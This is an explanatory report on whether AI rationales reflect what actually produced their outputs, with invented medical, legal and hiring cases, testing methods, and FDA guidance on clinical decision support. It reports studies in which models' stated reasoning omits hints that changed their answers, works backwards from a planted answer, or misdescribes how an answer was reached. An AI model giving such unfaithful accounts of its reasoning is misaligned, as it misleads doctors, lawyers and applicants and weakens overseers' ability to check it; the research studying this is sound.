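# How faithful AI explanations need to be in medicine, legal research and hiring

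## What a faithful explanation is, and what the three uses ask of it

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems give reasons for their results. A diagnostic program lists the symptoms behind its suggestion, a legal research tool cites court decisions, and software that screens job applicants notes which requirement a candidate misses. A rationale is the set of reasons a system states for an output, in any form, such as a sentence, a list of factors, a citation or step-by-step text. Researchers call a rationale faithful when the stated reasons are the ones that produced the output. A rationale can read well and be true in every detail but still be unfaithful, because something else produced the output. Three invented cases show how this can happen.

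A hospital doctor sees a 58-year-old woman with sudden breathlessness. The hospital uses clinical decision support, software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. The software suggests a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and lists a swollen left calf, a long flight the week before and low blood oxygen as its reasons. All three are in her record, and any doctor would accept them as grounds for suspecting a clot. But the suggestion came from the family doctor's referral letter, which ended with the words "clot in lung?". The software still suggests an embolism if the calf, flight and oxygen findings are deleted from the file, but it suggests pneumonia if the words in the letter are deleted instead.

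A junior lawyer asks a research tool whether a shopkeeper who kept paying rent after her lease ran out has a new lease. The tool drafts a memo that answers yes and cites an appeal court decision. The decision is real and supports the answer. However, the tool's language model (a program trained on a huge body of text to produce more text) had produced that answer from its training alone. The tool then searched for a decision with matching words and attached it.

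A woman applies for a job as a payroll clerk, and the employer's screening system rejects her. The reason on file is that she has never used the payroll program named in the advertisement. This is true, but other applicants who had never used it got interviews. Her score was low because of a three-year gap in her employment history.

### Five properties that come apart

Anyone who checked the stated reason in these cases would find nothing wrong with it, so "Is this a good explanation?" is too broad a question. Small variations on the embolism case are enough to distinguish five narrower questions.

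Causal faithfulness is the extent to which the stated reasons are the ones that produced the output. Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, frames it as a comparison between the factors an explanation implies were influential and the factors that were. For the breathless patient, the explanation implies that the calf, the flight and the oxygen reading influenced the output, but only the referral letter did.

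A rationale is complete if it includes every factor that mattered to the output. If the calf and the letter had both moved the software toward suggesting an embolism, a rationale that listed only the calf would name a real cause but leave out another. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat completeness as one of the conditions of a faithful explanation. They require only the causes that were critical to the conclusion, not every internal computation.

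Record accuracy means that the facts a rationale states about the patient, case or applicant match the record. Suppose a patient's file says that the patient's sister once had a clot, and the software misreads this as the patient's own history, relies on it and reports it. The rationale is then causally faithful but factually wrong. For a similar reason, *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) separates factual correctness, which depends on external facts, from plausibility, which depends on what the user finds meaningful.

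Source support is whether a cited source exists and backs the claim attached to it. The software might describe the patient correctly but cite a guideline for her treatment that covers only pregnant women. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish source support from causal faithfulness using the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. The model answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. It may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have had the answer from training and then found a document that agreed. The output is the same in both cases, and the citation supports the claim equally well. A model that matches words carelessly might also cite a document about Berlin's nightlife, which doesn't support the claim. Wallat and colleagues use the term "faithful citation" only when the document supports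 the claim and the answer causally depends on the document. Keeping these two tests separate is more useful here, because a lawyer can check support by reading the source but has no way to check causal dependence.

Plausibility is how convincing a rationale seems to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. If the software had given its real reason, "the referral letter mentions a clot", the rationale would have been faithful, complete and accurate, but the doctor would rightly have found it unconvincing. Plausibility also varies with the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that technical vocabulary may convince a layperson while a doctor spots flawed reasoning in the same text. A convincing reason for a wrong output is dangerous, and *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) calls it a misleading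 explanation ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). The embolism rationale is misleading in this sense if the woman has pneumonia.

The terms vary in meaning across the research literature and vendors' brochures. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* uses "truthfulness" as a synonym for faithfulness, while *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* uses it for factual correctness. Wallat and colleagues note that earlier work on cited answers used "answer faithfulness" for what this report calls source support. So a company that advertises faithful answers may be promising only that the answers match the documents.

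### An account of the output, or an argument for it

A rationale can serve as an account of how the output arose and as an argument that the output is right. The embolism rationale is a false account but a respectable argument. The doctor can test the argument without knowing anything about the software, by looking at the calf and applying what she knows about clots. Testing the account requires experiments on the software. Plausibility isn't enough to establish that the account is true or that the argument is sound. Record accuracy and source support concern the argument, while causal faithfulness and completeness concern the account.

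The distinction is older than AI. Philosophers of science separate the context of discovery, meaning how someone came to a conclusion, from the context of justification, meaning the reasons that support it. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, applies this to judges. People expect a written judgment to give the facts, the legal sources and the reasoning that connects them, not the judge's mood or brain activity. Using credit scoring as an example, Górski concludes that someone who receives an automated decision needs a justification far more than a technical description of the model. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), citing Tajouri and colleagues, also distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a decision was made, from a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable.

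Judges need not disclose their mental processes, and some object more generally that requiring faithfulness holds machines to a stricter standard than people. Barez and colleagues give three replies. First, in critical fields, others can cross-examine a person's stated reasons against documents and other direct evidence, whereas people often use a model's stated reasons without this check. Second, training can push a model, by design or by accident, toward text that conceals what drives its output. Third, researchers may inspect a model's internal workings, which nobody may do to a judge. The first reply seems to me the strongest, but it also limits the demand for faithfulness, because much of the objection to an unfaithful rationale no longer applies where cross-examination does take place.

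Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that clinicians treat a language model's explanations of itself as arguments to evaluate. In their medical example, the model sets out the evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis and leaves the decision to the doctor. But Herrewijnen and colleagues also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. These positions are in tension, because if the doctor judges the argument on its merits, it should not matter whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. Which position fits depends on how much the reader can check alone, and that differs sharply between doctors, lawyers and job applicants.

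The label on an explanation also matters, because people normally assume that someone who gives reasons for a decision is reporting what led them to it. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* argues that they carry this assumption over to AI. A sound argument labelled "why the system suggested this" therefore misinforms the reader about the system if the system didn't rely on that argument, even when it is right about the patient.

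The confusion arises most easily with a chain of thought, the step-by-step text a language model writes before its answer. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm, a model writes that the third side is 13 cm, adds the three lengths and answers 30 cm. Because the steps come first, they seem to show how the model reached the answer, and they may. But Barez and colleagues imagine that the question includes a false line, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model might copy 32 into its last step and never mention the line. The text would then be, at least in part, a post hoc rationale, meaning one produced to fit an output reached in some other way. Despite its name, a post hoc rationale can appear before the answer. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) describes a similar problem with language models' accounts of human choices,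 where accurate prediction followed by a persuasive account can pass for an explanation.

### From "is it faithful?" to "faithful enough for what?"

The vocabulary draws heavily on an opinion piece by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They complained that their colleagues often confused plausibility with faithfulness. They defined plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They wrote that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for that judge.

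They also warned against assuming that an explanation is faithful because it is useful. A system might, for example, explain its answers by highlighting random nouns and verbs in a text when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, since sensible-looking highlights go with right answers, but the highlights would not show which words the model used. Readers also cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation carefully, because they would already need to understand the model, and then they would not need the explanation. Their companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), argued that people who ask for an explanation of an AI decision want to understand the decision process, not to be persuaded that the decision is correct.

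Jacovi and Goldberg called strict faithfulness a "unicorn". Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it departs from the model's reasoning. They asked instead for graded measures that would show when a method is faithful enough to be useful in practice. Researchers still have no agreed measure. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so they rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating those tests as an open problem.

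How faithful an explanation needs to be also depends on its purpose. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) called on the field to work out systematically which applications need faithfulness and which need plausibility. In one of their examples, a physician uses a model that predicts epilepsy. The model's explanation cites white blood cell counts and serotonin levels, but the prediction really relies on the day of the week of the appointment. Reassured by the explanation, the physician accepts a prediction with no medical basis. In another example, a student asks for the value of 5! (five factorial). The model may simply have memorized the answer, 120, but reporting that would teach the student nothing, while showing 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 teaches the method. Agarwal and colleagues placed health care, finance and law among the fields that demand faithfulness,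 and storytelling and education among those that can put plausibility first.

That sorting is based on the stakes, which are a poor guide on their own. Agarwal and colleagues locate the clinical danger in doctors accepting an explanation without any sanity checks, so much depends on which checks the reader can make. A lawyer who has a citation can check an explanation better than a rejected job applicant can, though the applicant's case may matter just as much to her. Agarwal and colleagues' broader principle, that an explanation's value depends on its user's goals, is a better starting point.

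### Who reads the reason, and what happens next

In medicine the reader is a clinician who also has evidence from the patient, the test results and her own training. She may order a scan, start a blood thinner or set the suggestion aside. Any harm from a false rationale falls on the patient, who may take an unnecessary drug or go untreated for pneumonia. The most obvious danger is false facts about the patient, many of which the clinician can catch. The danger in the embolism case is harder to see. The software repeats the family doctor's guess, but its explanation looks like an independent reading of the signs. The apparent agreement makes the clinician more confident, although she has counted one piece of evidence twice. A hospital that believes the software relies on calf findings and oxygen levels will also trust it with patients whose letters contain no guess.

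In legal research the reader is a lawyer, who should read the cited decision before relying on it in advice or a court filing. The claim reaches more people than a clinical suggestion does, including a client, an opponent and perhaps a judge, and they will all look to the decision rather than the tool. A client whose case rests on a decision that does not exist, or does not support the point, may lose the point and still pay for the work. Source support therefore matters most. Once the lawyer has confirmed that the decision supports the tool's "yes", how the tool arrived at that answer matters much less. It still matters somewhat, because a tool that starts from an answer and looks for agreement may never find the decisions that go the other way. The lawyer can address that risk by searching for contrary decisions, again without access to the model.

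In hiring, recruiters and applicants use an explanation differently. A recruiter uses it to decide whom to interview, and can compare it with the application. The applicant, if she receives it at all, uses it to decide what to do after the decision. The payroll clerk may spend two months learning the program and apply again, only to be rejected for the same gap in her work history. Had she known the gap mattered, she could have explained that she was caring for her father. She can confirm that the stated reason is true of her, but she cannot see the other applications or the scoring, so she cannot tell whether it was why she was rejected.

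A better argument for the rejection would not help her either. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes justifying a model, which concerns its use across everyone it may affect, from challenging an individual decision. Proof that the system picks good clerks on average would help the employer decide whether to use it, but would not explain why she was rejected. She needs an account of how the system reached its decision, and so does the employer, which may be turning away good clerks under a rule about employment gaps that nobody there chose.

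## How faithfulness is tested, and what the tests can show

In most tests of faithfulness, a tester changes the input or part of the stated reasoning, reruns the system and compares the answers. The employer or its vendor could rerun the screening system with the gap in the rejected payroll clerk's work history filled in, though the clerk herself could not. An ablation test removes a factor that the rationale cites to see whether the answer changes. A hint test adds a cue that sways the answer and checks whether the rationale mentions the cue's influence. A prediction test checks whether reading a rationale helps someone predict the system's answer to a changed input.

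### Four conditions for a faithful chain of thought

Barez and colleagues list four conditions that a chain of thought must meet to be a faithful explanation. Causal relevance requires each stated step to affect the conclusion. If a tester can replace "the left calf is swollen" with "the left calf is normal" and the diagnosis stays the same, the step is irrelevant. Causal dependence requires the conclusion to come from the stated reasoning. Correct remarks about blood clots fail this condition if the model based its diagnosis only on the referral letter. Completeness requires the text to include every critical cause of the conclusion. Soundness requires the reasoning to meet the standards of its field, such as logic or the constraints of the law.

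Soundness fits awkwardly with the other three conditions. Barez and colleagues concede that a faithful text need not be sound, because the model may itself reason badly, yet they call all four conditions jointly necessary. The concession seems right. If a program misreads a two-hour flight as a twelve-hour one, relies on the mistake and reports it, the report is a faithful account of bad reasoning, and a hospital would need that account to find the fault. Soundness concerns whether the argument is good, which a tester can check by reading. The other three conditions concern causes, so testing them requires experiments.

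Few researchers run those experiments before they rely on a chain of thought. Barez and colleagues used a language model to sort 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and found that 21.7% built a method or a safety argument that would fail if the text did not accurately describe the model's reasoning. The same was true of 14 of 35 medical papers and 3 of 13 papers in law and finance. The samples are small, but they suggest that medical papers, at least, rely on the text being accurate more often than papers in the field as a whole.

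### Removing a cited factor

Imagine a program that suggests a urinary infection and cites four factors: burning pain, fever, cloudy urine and the patient's age. A tester makes four copies of the record, deletes one factor from each and runs the program on all four. Without the burning pain, it suggests a kidney stone. Without the fever, it suggests an irritated bladder. Deleting the cloudy urine or the age makes no difference. The ablation score is the share of cited factors whose removal changes the answer:

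ablation score = cited factors whose removal changes the answer ÷ all cited factors = 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5

A score of 1 means every cited factor made a difference, and a score of 0 means none did when removed alone. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so one rerun per factor may mislead. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) therefore measures how often the output changes when a factor changes, and calls this rate the factor's necessity. If deleting the fever changes the suggestion in 14 of 20 runs, its necessity is 0.7. A tester also needs to rerun the unchanged record, because a program whose answers vary on identical input will seem to depend on every factor tested.

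The main flaw in the score appears when a program has more than one good reason for its answer. Suppose a program suggests scarlet fever and cites a sandpapery rash and a swollen red tongue. The table shows what happens for three ways the program might use those signs.

| How the program uses the signs | Remove the rash | Remove the tongue finding | Remove both | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
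| Either sign is enough | No change | No change | Answer changes | 0 of 2 |
| It needs both signs | Answer changes | Answer changes | Answer changes | 2 of 2 |
| It uses neither sign | No change | No change | No change | 0 of 2 |

A test that removes one cited sign at a time can't distinguish a program that used two signs, either of which was enough for its answer, from one that cited both but used neither. Each program scores zero because its answer doesn't change. Removing the two signs together distinguishes the programs, because only the one that used them changes its answer.

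Another remedy is to keep one factor, remove the other information that can be changed, and measure how often the output stays the same. *Necessary or Sufficient?* calls this measure sufficiency. The rash has zero necessity but full sufficiency in the program that accepts either sign, and the reverse in the program that needs both. A tester who measures only necessity or only sufficiency will therefore misjudge one of the programs.

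Shapley methods, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes, go further and estimate what each piece of input contributes across many combinations. For the program that accepts either sign, removing the rash and then the tongue finding changes the answer only at the second step, so the tongue finding gets the credit. In the reverse order, the rash gets it. Averaged over the two orders, each sign scores one half, while a factor the program ignores scores zero.

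Joint removal can require many runs, since three factors give eight versions of a record and twenty give more than a million. Removing enough of any record will also change almost any diagnosis, so a tester should compare the result with the effect of removing the same number of uncited factors. In the embolism case from the previous section, joint removal shows that the cited findings were not necessary for the software's suggestion, since it kept the suggestion without them, and not sufficient, since it dropped the suggestion when the letter's words were removed.

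Redundancy is common in practice. *IDEA* (2026), which presents a system that makes decisions from weighted factors, reports that removing a single factor cut accuracy by only 1.4% to 3.2% on average, because correlated factors made up for the loss. The largest drop was 8.4%, from removing job stability in a set of German credit decisions. As more factors were removed, accuracy fell slowly until about 30% were missing and then fell faster. Accuracy is a coarser measure than whether each answer changes, but this is the kind of redundancy that makes a test fail when it removes only one factor at a time.

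The same thing happens when testers delete steps from a chain of thought instead of facts from a record. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's explanation that the square root of 144 is 12. The model still answered 12. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) measured how much of a chain of thought is unnecessary for the answer. Redundancy was 0.46 with ordinary prompts and 0.32 with prompts that asked for brevity. It was 0.58 on easy problems and 0.34 on hard ones, which fits the view, reported by Barez and colleagues, that models depend more on their written steps on difficult tasks.

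Barez and colleagues count a reasoning step as causally irrelevant if deleting it doesn't change the answer. But they also explain that a model may have several internal routes to one answer, and that another can take over when one fails. Suppose a model finds the square root of 144 both by remembering that 12 × 12 is 144 and by calculating it another way. If the step citing 12 × 12 is deleted and the answer stays the same, that step still described something the model did. Deletion alone therefore can't show whether a step reflects the model's reasoning or was only added to the explanation.

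A changed answer can be equally hard to interpret. If testers delete a patient's oxygen reading, the program may treat the blank as "not measured", "normal" or a sign of a corrupt file. Barez and colleagues raise the same problem for edited reasoning, since a text with a step missing may be unlike anything the model would write, and the model's answer may change for that reason alone. Replacing the oxygen reading with a normal value is usually better than deleting it, if the rest of the record still makes sense.

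The main limitation of the ablation score is that it leaves out factors the rationale never mentions. If the software's output had depended equally on the swollen calf and the referral letter, and needed both, a rationale that cited only the calf would still score 1 of 1. A tester can remove uncited factors too. *Necessary or Sufficient?* asked models for the three factors that most influenced each output, then tested both cited and uncited factors. When the models acted as advisers, at least one uncited factor had a higher necessity than the weakest cited one in 57.6% of responses, and a higher sufficiency in 58.1%. When the models monitored prompts, the rates were 25.8% and 8.9%. So a list of three reasons often omits a stronger one, and how often depends heavily on the task. Even this wider test covers only the factors that the tester thought to vary.

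### Adding a hint and looking for it in the rationale

A hint test detects omissions by planting a factor in the prompt, so that the tester knows what the model's explanation should mention. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations omitted the pattern and gave other reasons for the answers it had produced.

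In 2025 the AI company Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering, using six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so length is not evidence of faithfulness.

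Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models whose developers publish their weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour). The procedure has four steps:

1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option chosen at random.
3. Count the hint as influential only if the model switches to that option.
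4. In those cases, check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning admits the influence:

admission rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint ÷ all influenced answers

Young used 498 questions, 300 from a broad academic test and 198 from a graduate-level science test. One hint attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor, and another told the model that it had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. Others placed the answer in data tags that looked hidden, in a description of the automatic grader or in a supposedly stolen answer key. The last type listed the target option first, but it changed too few answers for the main comparison.

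The text hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them (69.7%). Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear advantage for larger ones. Rates also varied by type of hint, from 79.4% for the stolen answer key and 77.7% for the grader to 53.9% for the professor and 35.5% for the model's own supposed earlier answer. The family doctor's "clot in lung?" is more like the professor's opinion than the stolen key, so the test often finds omissions like the one in the embolism case. However, the test used exam questions, so its percentages should not be applied to hospital software.

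The percentages also depend on how the text is judged. Young first used keyword rules, with a panel of three language models for unclear cases, and got an overall rate of 82.6%. The lower figure of 69.7% came from a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint or merely mentioned it. For the professor hint, the two methods gave 97.3% and 53.9%. A text that mentions the professor, works through the problem and arrives at the professor's answer passes a keyword rule, but a stricter judge may decide that it doesn't disclose how the answer really depended on the hint. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by one method and seventh by the other, so the results only weakly support Young's conclusion that the ranking of the models is stable across the two methods.

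Studies report different admission rates even for the same model. For DeepSeek-R1, Anthropic found 39%, Young found 74.8%, and James Chua and Owain Evans, whose work Barez and colleagues cite, found 59%. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, the judges applied different criteria, and the model may have changed between studies. An admission rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, and a buyer learns very little from a vendor that quotes a rate without these details.

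Many reasoning models produce a long working text followed by a short final answer, and products often show only the answer. Young used a simple keyword search and found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young calls this gap suppression, but the prompts asked for a single option, so some of the final answers may simply have been brief. Either way, a clinician or applicant who receives only the final answer would usually not learn of the hint's influence.

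Barez and colleagues note that a high admission rate on a hint test does not show that the other stated steps contributed to the answer, or that the model disclosed every other influence. The test also counts only answers that change, so it misses a hint that strengthens a conclusion the model would have reached anyway. A doctor who takes that conclusion as independent support would want to know about the hint. Barez and colleagues also cite Zaman and Srivastava, who argue that the test can overstate unfaithfulness because a chain of thought may be faithful without naming the hint.

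A model that acknowledges one kind of hint may not acknowledge another. Young cites an experiment on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A buyer who tested it only with harmful hints would greatly overestimate how faithful its explanations are.

Occasionally researchers can look inside a model and see what the hint did. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem to which the testers added the hint that the answer is 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4. Such analysis is slow and needs access to the model's internals, which hospitals, law firms and employers rarely have.

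### Predicting the answer to a changed input

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that hint tests will stop working as models improve, because the tests need models that follow hints and better models do so less often. Young's experiments still produced cases to examine, with the average share of hinted questions on which a model switched its answer ranging from 20.2% to 44.6%, but some of the hints were blunt. Mayne and colleagues propose instead to measure what an explanation reveals, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will behave on similar inputs.

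Suppose a model predicts heart disease in a patient and explains that his age was the deciding factor. An observer then guesses what the model will predict for a patient with the same symptoms who is twenty years younger. If the explanation is faithful, reading it should make the guess more accurate. Mayne and colleagues ran this test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the leading models at the time. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, acted as observers. Each observer guessed once with only the original question and answer, and once with the explanation as well.

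The 7,000 pairs of questions came from seven public datasets on heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. The changed question usually described a real case from the same dataset that differed from the original in no more than two features. Using real cases avoids the impossible patients that artificial edits can create. Mayne and colleagues found that Matton's method of changing one concept at a time produced medically inconsistent cases when they applied it to the breast cancer data.

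Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

predictive gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If observers guess correctly 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, they have gained 9 points out of a possible 30, so the predictive gain is 0.30. A gain of 1 means the explanation made predictions perfect, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative value means it made predictions worse.

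Every model's explanations improved prediction accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, which gives predictive gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. The average gain was 42.8% on the diabetes questions but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. The gains fell short of 100% partly because a model that answers inconsistently cannot be predicted perfectly, whatever its explanations. For one model with a gain of 35.6%, Mayne and colleagues calculated that even an ideal observer could have reached only 77.8%.

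An explanation might help people predict a model's answers merely because it is sensible. A competent account of why a patient probably has heart disease would help someone guess what a competent model will conclude about the next patient, whoever wrote the account. Mayne and colleagues tested for this by swapping each explanation for one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

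The same comparison shows that this advantage is small. In the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations produced a gain of 35.9%, and the outsiders' explanations produced a gain of 31.7%. Across the five families, an outsider's explanation delivered between 88% and 95% of the gain from a model's own explanation. Most of the measured gain therefore comes from information that a model with no access to the original reasoning could supply. That information is useful to an observer, but it is weak evidence that the stated reasons caused the output.

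Mayne and colleagues also counted highly misleading explanations, meaning those after which all five observers guessed wrong. The rate was about 15% for the smallest models and about 7% for the leading ones. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved and killed the men. The principle it cited had not decided the case, and nobody could have discovered this by reading the explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

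On the income questions, changing someone's education or occupation made a highly misleading explanation more likely, while changing race, sex or age did not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the failures mostly reflect difficulty in describing complicated criteria, not an attempt to hide bias. But the result is an average over one dataset, so it cannot show that a particular applicant received the true reason. They also warn that an average-case measure may not be enough where safety is critical.

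The choice of changed inputs also limits what a prediction test can reveal. If the test never changes whether a referral letter suggests a clot, it will miss the software's reliance on letters. The cited reasons may even predict the software's output well when it relies on something else. Family doctors tend to suspect a clot in patients with swollen calves, so an observer who believes the software relies on the calf will guess its output correctly much of the time.

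Barez and colleagues accept that a chain of thought can be informative, but object to treating it as sufficient without further checks. That objection is compatible with a gain of about a third, with roughly one explanation in fourteen misleading every observer. Mayne and colleagues do refute the stronger view that such explanations are worthless as evidence about the model. A hospital can use them to get a rough idea of how its software treats types of patient, but they are much less useful to a doctor who wants to know why the software flagged a particular patient.

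An explanation can be false even if it lets an observer predict a model's answers perfectly. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by looking up an approximate sum, something near 36 plus something near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one. An observer who believed that description could still predict the model's answer to every sum it gets right.

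*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) states the general point as a theorem: if two mechanisms respond identically to every change a tester makes, no test based on those responses can tell which one the model is using, however often the test is repeated. Testers can get around this by making new kinds of changes or by examining the model's internals. For someone who uses the software, the difference would not affect treatment if the two mechanisms agreed on every possible patient. The risk is that they may recommend different treatments for patients unlike any in the test.

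### Whether one score can serve every field

Mohammad and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that each system could be given a single faithfulness score, with a pass mark for hospitals, law firms and employers. They studied detectors, which are programs that judge automatically whether a chain of thought is faithful. Their collection of nearly 15,000 reasoning texts came from 750 questions in mathematics, common sense and general reasoning.

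A detector based on editing the reasoning scored 0.85 on the kind of material it was trained on, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.61 in a new subject area, 0.64 on a different model and 0.57 in another language. Mohammad and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a detector trained on school mathematics will work on medical diagnoses. They also found that detectors' verdicts often changed after retraining from a different random starting point. They attribute over 80% of the instability to this chance variation, but in their own breakdown the share is that high for only one of the six detectors and about 30% for the rest.

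They also argue that what counts as faithful depends partly on the field. In law, they write, a faithful chain of reasoning must follow precedent as well as logic, and a text that ignores settled case law may be faithful in isolation but unfaithful as legal reasoning. In medicine, faithfulness includes agreement with guidelines on the standard of care. They advise organisations to write down such criteria and test against them.

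The advice is good, but the label can cause the confusion that Jacovi and Goldberg complained of, because precedent and guidelines are standards for the argument, not for the account of how the output arose. If an organisation combines them with causal faithfulness in one score, a high mark for following guidelines can hide a low one for reporting the true cause. It is better to use one meaning of causal faithfulness across all fields and report the other properties separately. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also concludes that no single metric is enough for every task and application.

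Even if fields define faithfulness the same way, they may need different thresholds for passing an explanation, because the consequences of errors differ. Mohammad and colleagues suggest that missing an unfaithful explanation is the worse mistake in medicine, while in legal auditing too many false alarms may wear out reviewers. They recommend a threshold of about 0.4 for medicine and 0.6 for law. But under their rule, a detector passes any text that scores above the threshold, so a text that scores 0.5 would pass in medicine and fail in law, the reverse of what they intend. Medicine needs the higher threshold to catch more unfaithful explanations.

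The test should also suit the use. A hospital can remove findings from old records, one at a time and together, and can add a colleague's guess to see whether the software repeats it as its own conclusion. An employer worried about a factor that no rationale would mention can change only the name on a résumé. A law firm needs these experiments less, because its lawyers can read the cited decision.

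## What a clinician must be able to review

Hospitals can run these tests on their software, but doctors can't run them while a patient is waiting. US law relies instead on doctors being able to check the advice themselves. Software that advises health professionals is not regulated as a medical device if they can independently review the basis of its recommendations and it meets three other criteria. If it fails any of the four, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate it as a device, which may mean reviewing it before it goes on sale.

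Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The criteria are:

1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or continuous glucose readings.
2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's record, single test results or published guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition, or gives her recommendations about them.
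4. Its developer intends her to be able to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides what to do for a patient.

The exemption is for software whose users have medical training, so software that advises patients or their carers cannot qualify, however clear its explanations are. The exemption also does not give patients a right to an explanation, whereas European Union law gives people that right for some automated decisions about them.

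*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), an FDA guidance document dated 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The guidance isn't binding, and a developer may meet the fourth criterion in a way it doesn't describe. It includes dozens of examples of software that the FDA does and does not intend to regulate, which are often more informative than the general statements.

### What the FDA asks developers to disclose

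The FDA wants the software or its labelling to identify the medical information the software needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be. For the embolism software described earlier, an accurate list would include referral letters as well as oxygen readings. Such a list needs to be causally faithful only at a coarse level. A doctor who saw "referral letters" on it would learn that a letter could affect the suggestion, but not that the words "clot in lung?" had determined the suggestion for this patient.

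Developers should also summarise how the software arrives at recommendations, for example by statistical modelling, an expert panel's rules or AI. The FDA adds that a professional will understand the basis better if she can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, such as by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. This item comes closest to requiring causal faithfulness for a single recommendation, because a description of logic that the software did not use is false.

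The FDA also asks for a description of the data behind the software and the results of clinical studies that tested it. The description helps a doctor judge whether the data represent her own patients, since a tool that performed well in city hospitals may do worse in a rural clinic with older patients. Both items help her decide how far to trust the tool in general, but they do not show whether the reasons it gives for a particular suggestion are the real ones.

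The output should also point out missing, corrupted or unexpected values. If a nurse types an oxygen level of 29% instead of 92%, the software should flag the figure rather than use it without warning. This requirement for record accuracy covers gaps as well as errors. A doctor who learns that the software never received a kidney test result can discount a drug recommendation that depends on kidney function.

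Finally, the FDA says that recommendations should rest on inputs that "do not omit material information". This applies to the information used to make the recommendation, not to what the explanation lists. Suppose a program recommends ibuprofen without having received the medication list, which shows that the patient takes a blood thinner. The program could give a complete account of its reasons and still fail this item. The FDA's request to identify the inputs that the software used is what calls for completeness in this report's sense. The FDA also warns against information overload and suggests putting the information most relevant to the decision first, which fits the view of Barez and colleagues that an explanation needs only the critical causes.

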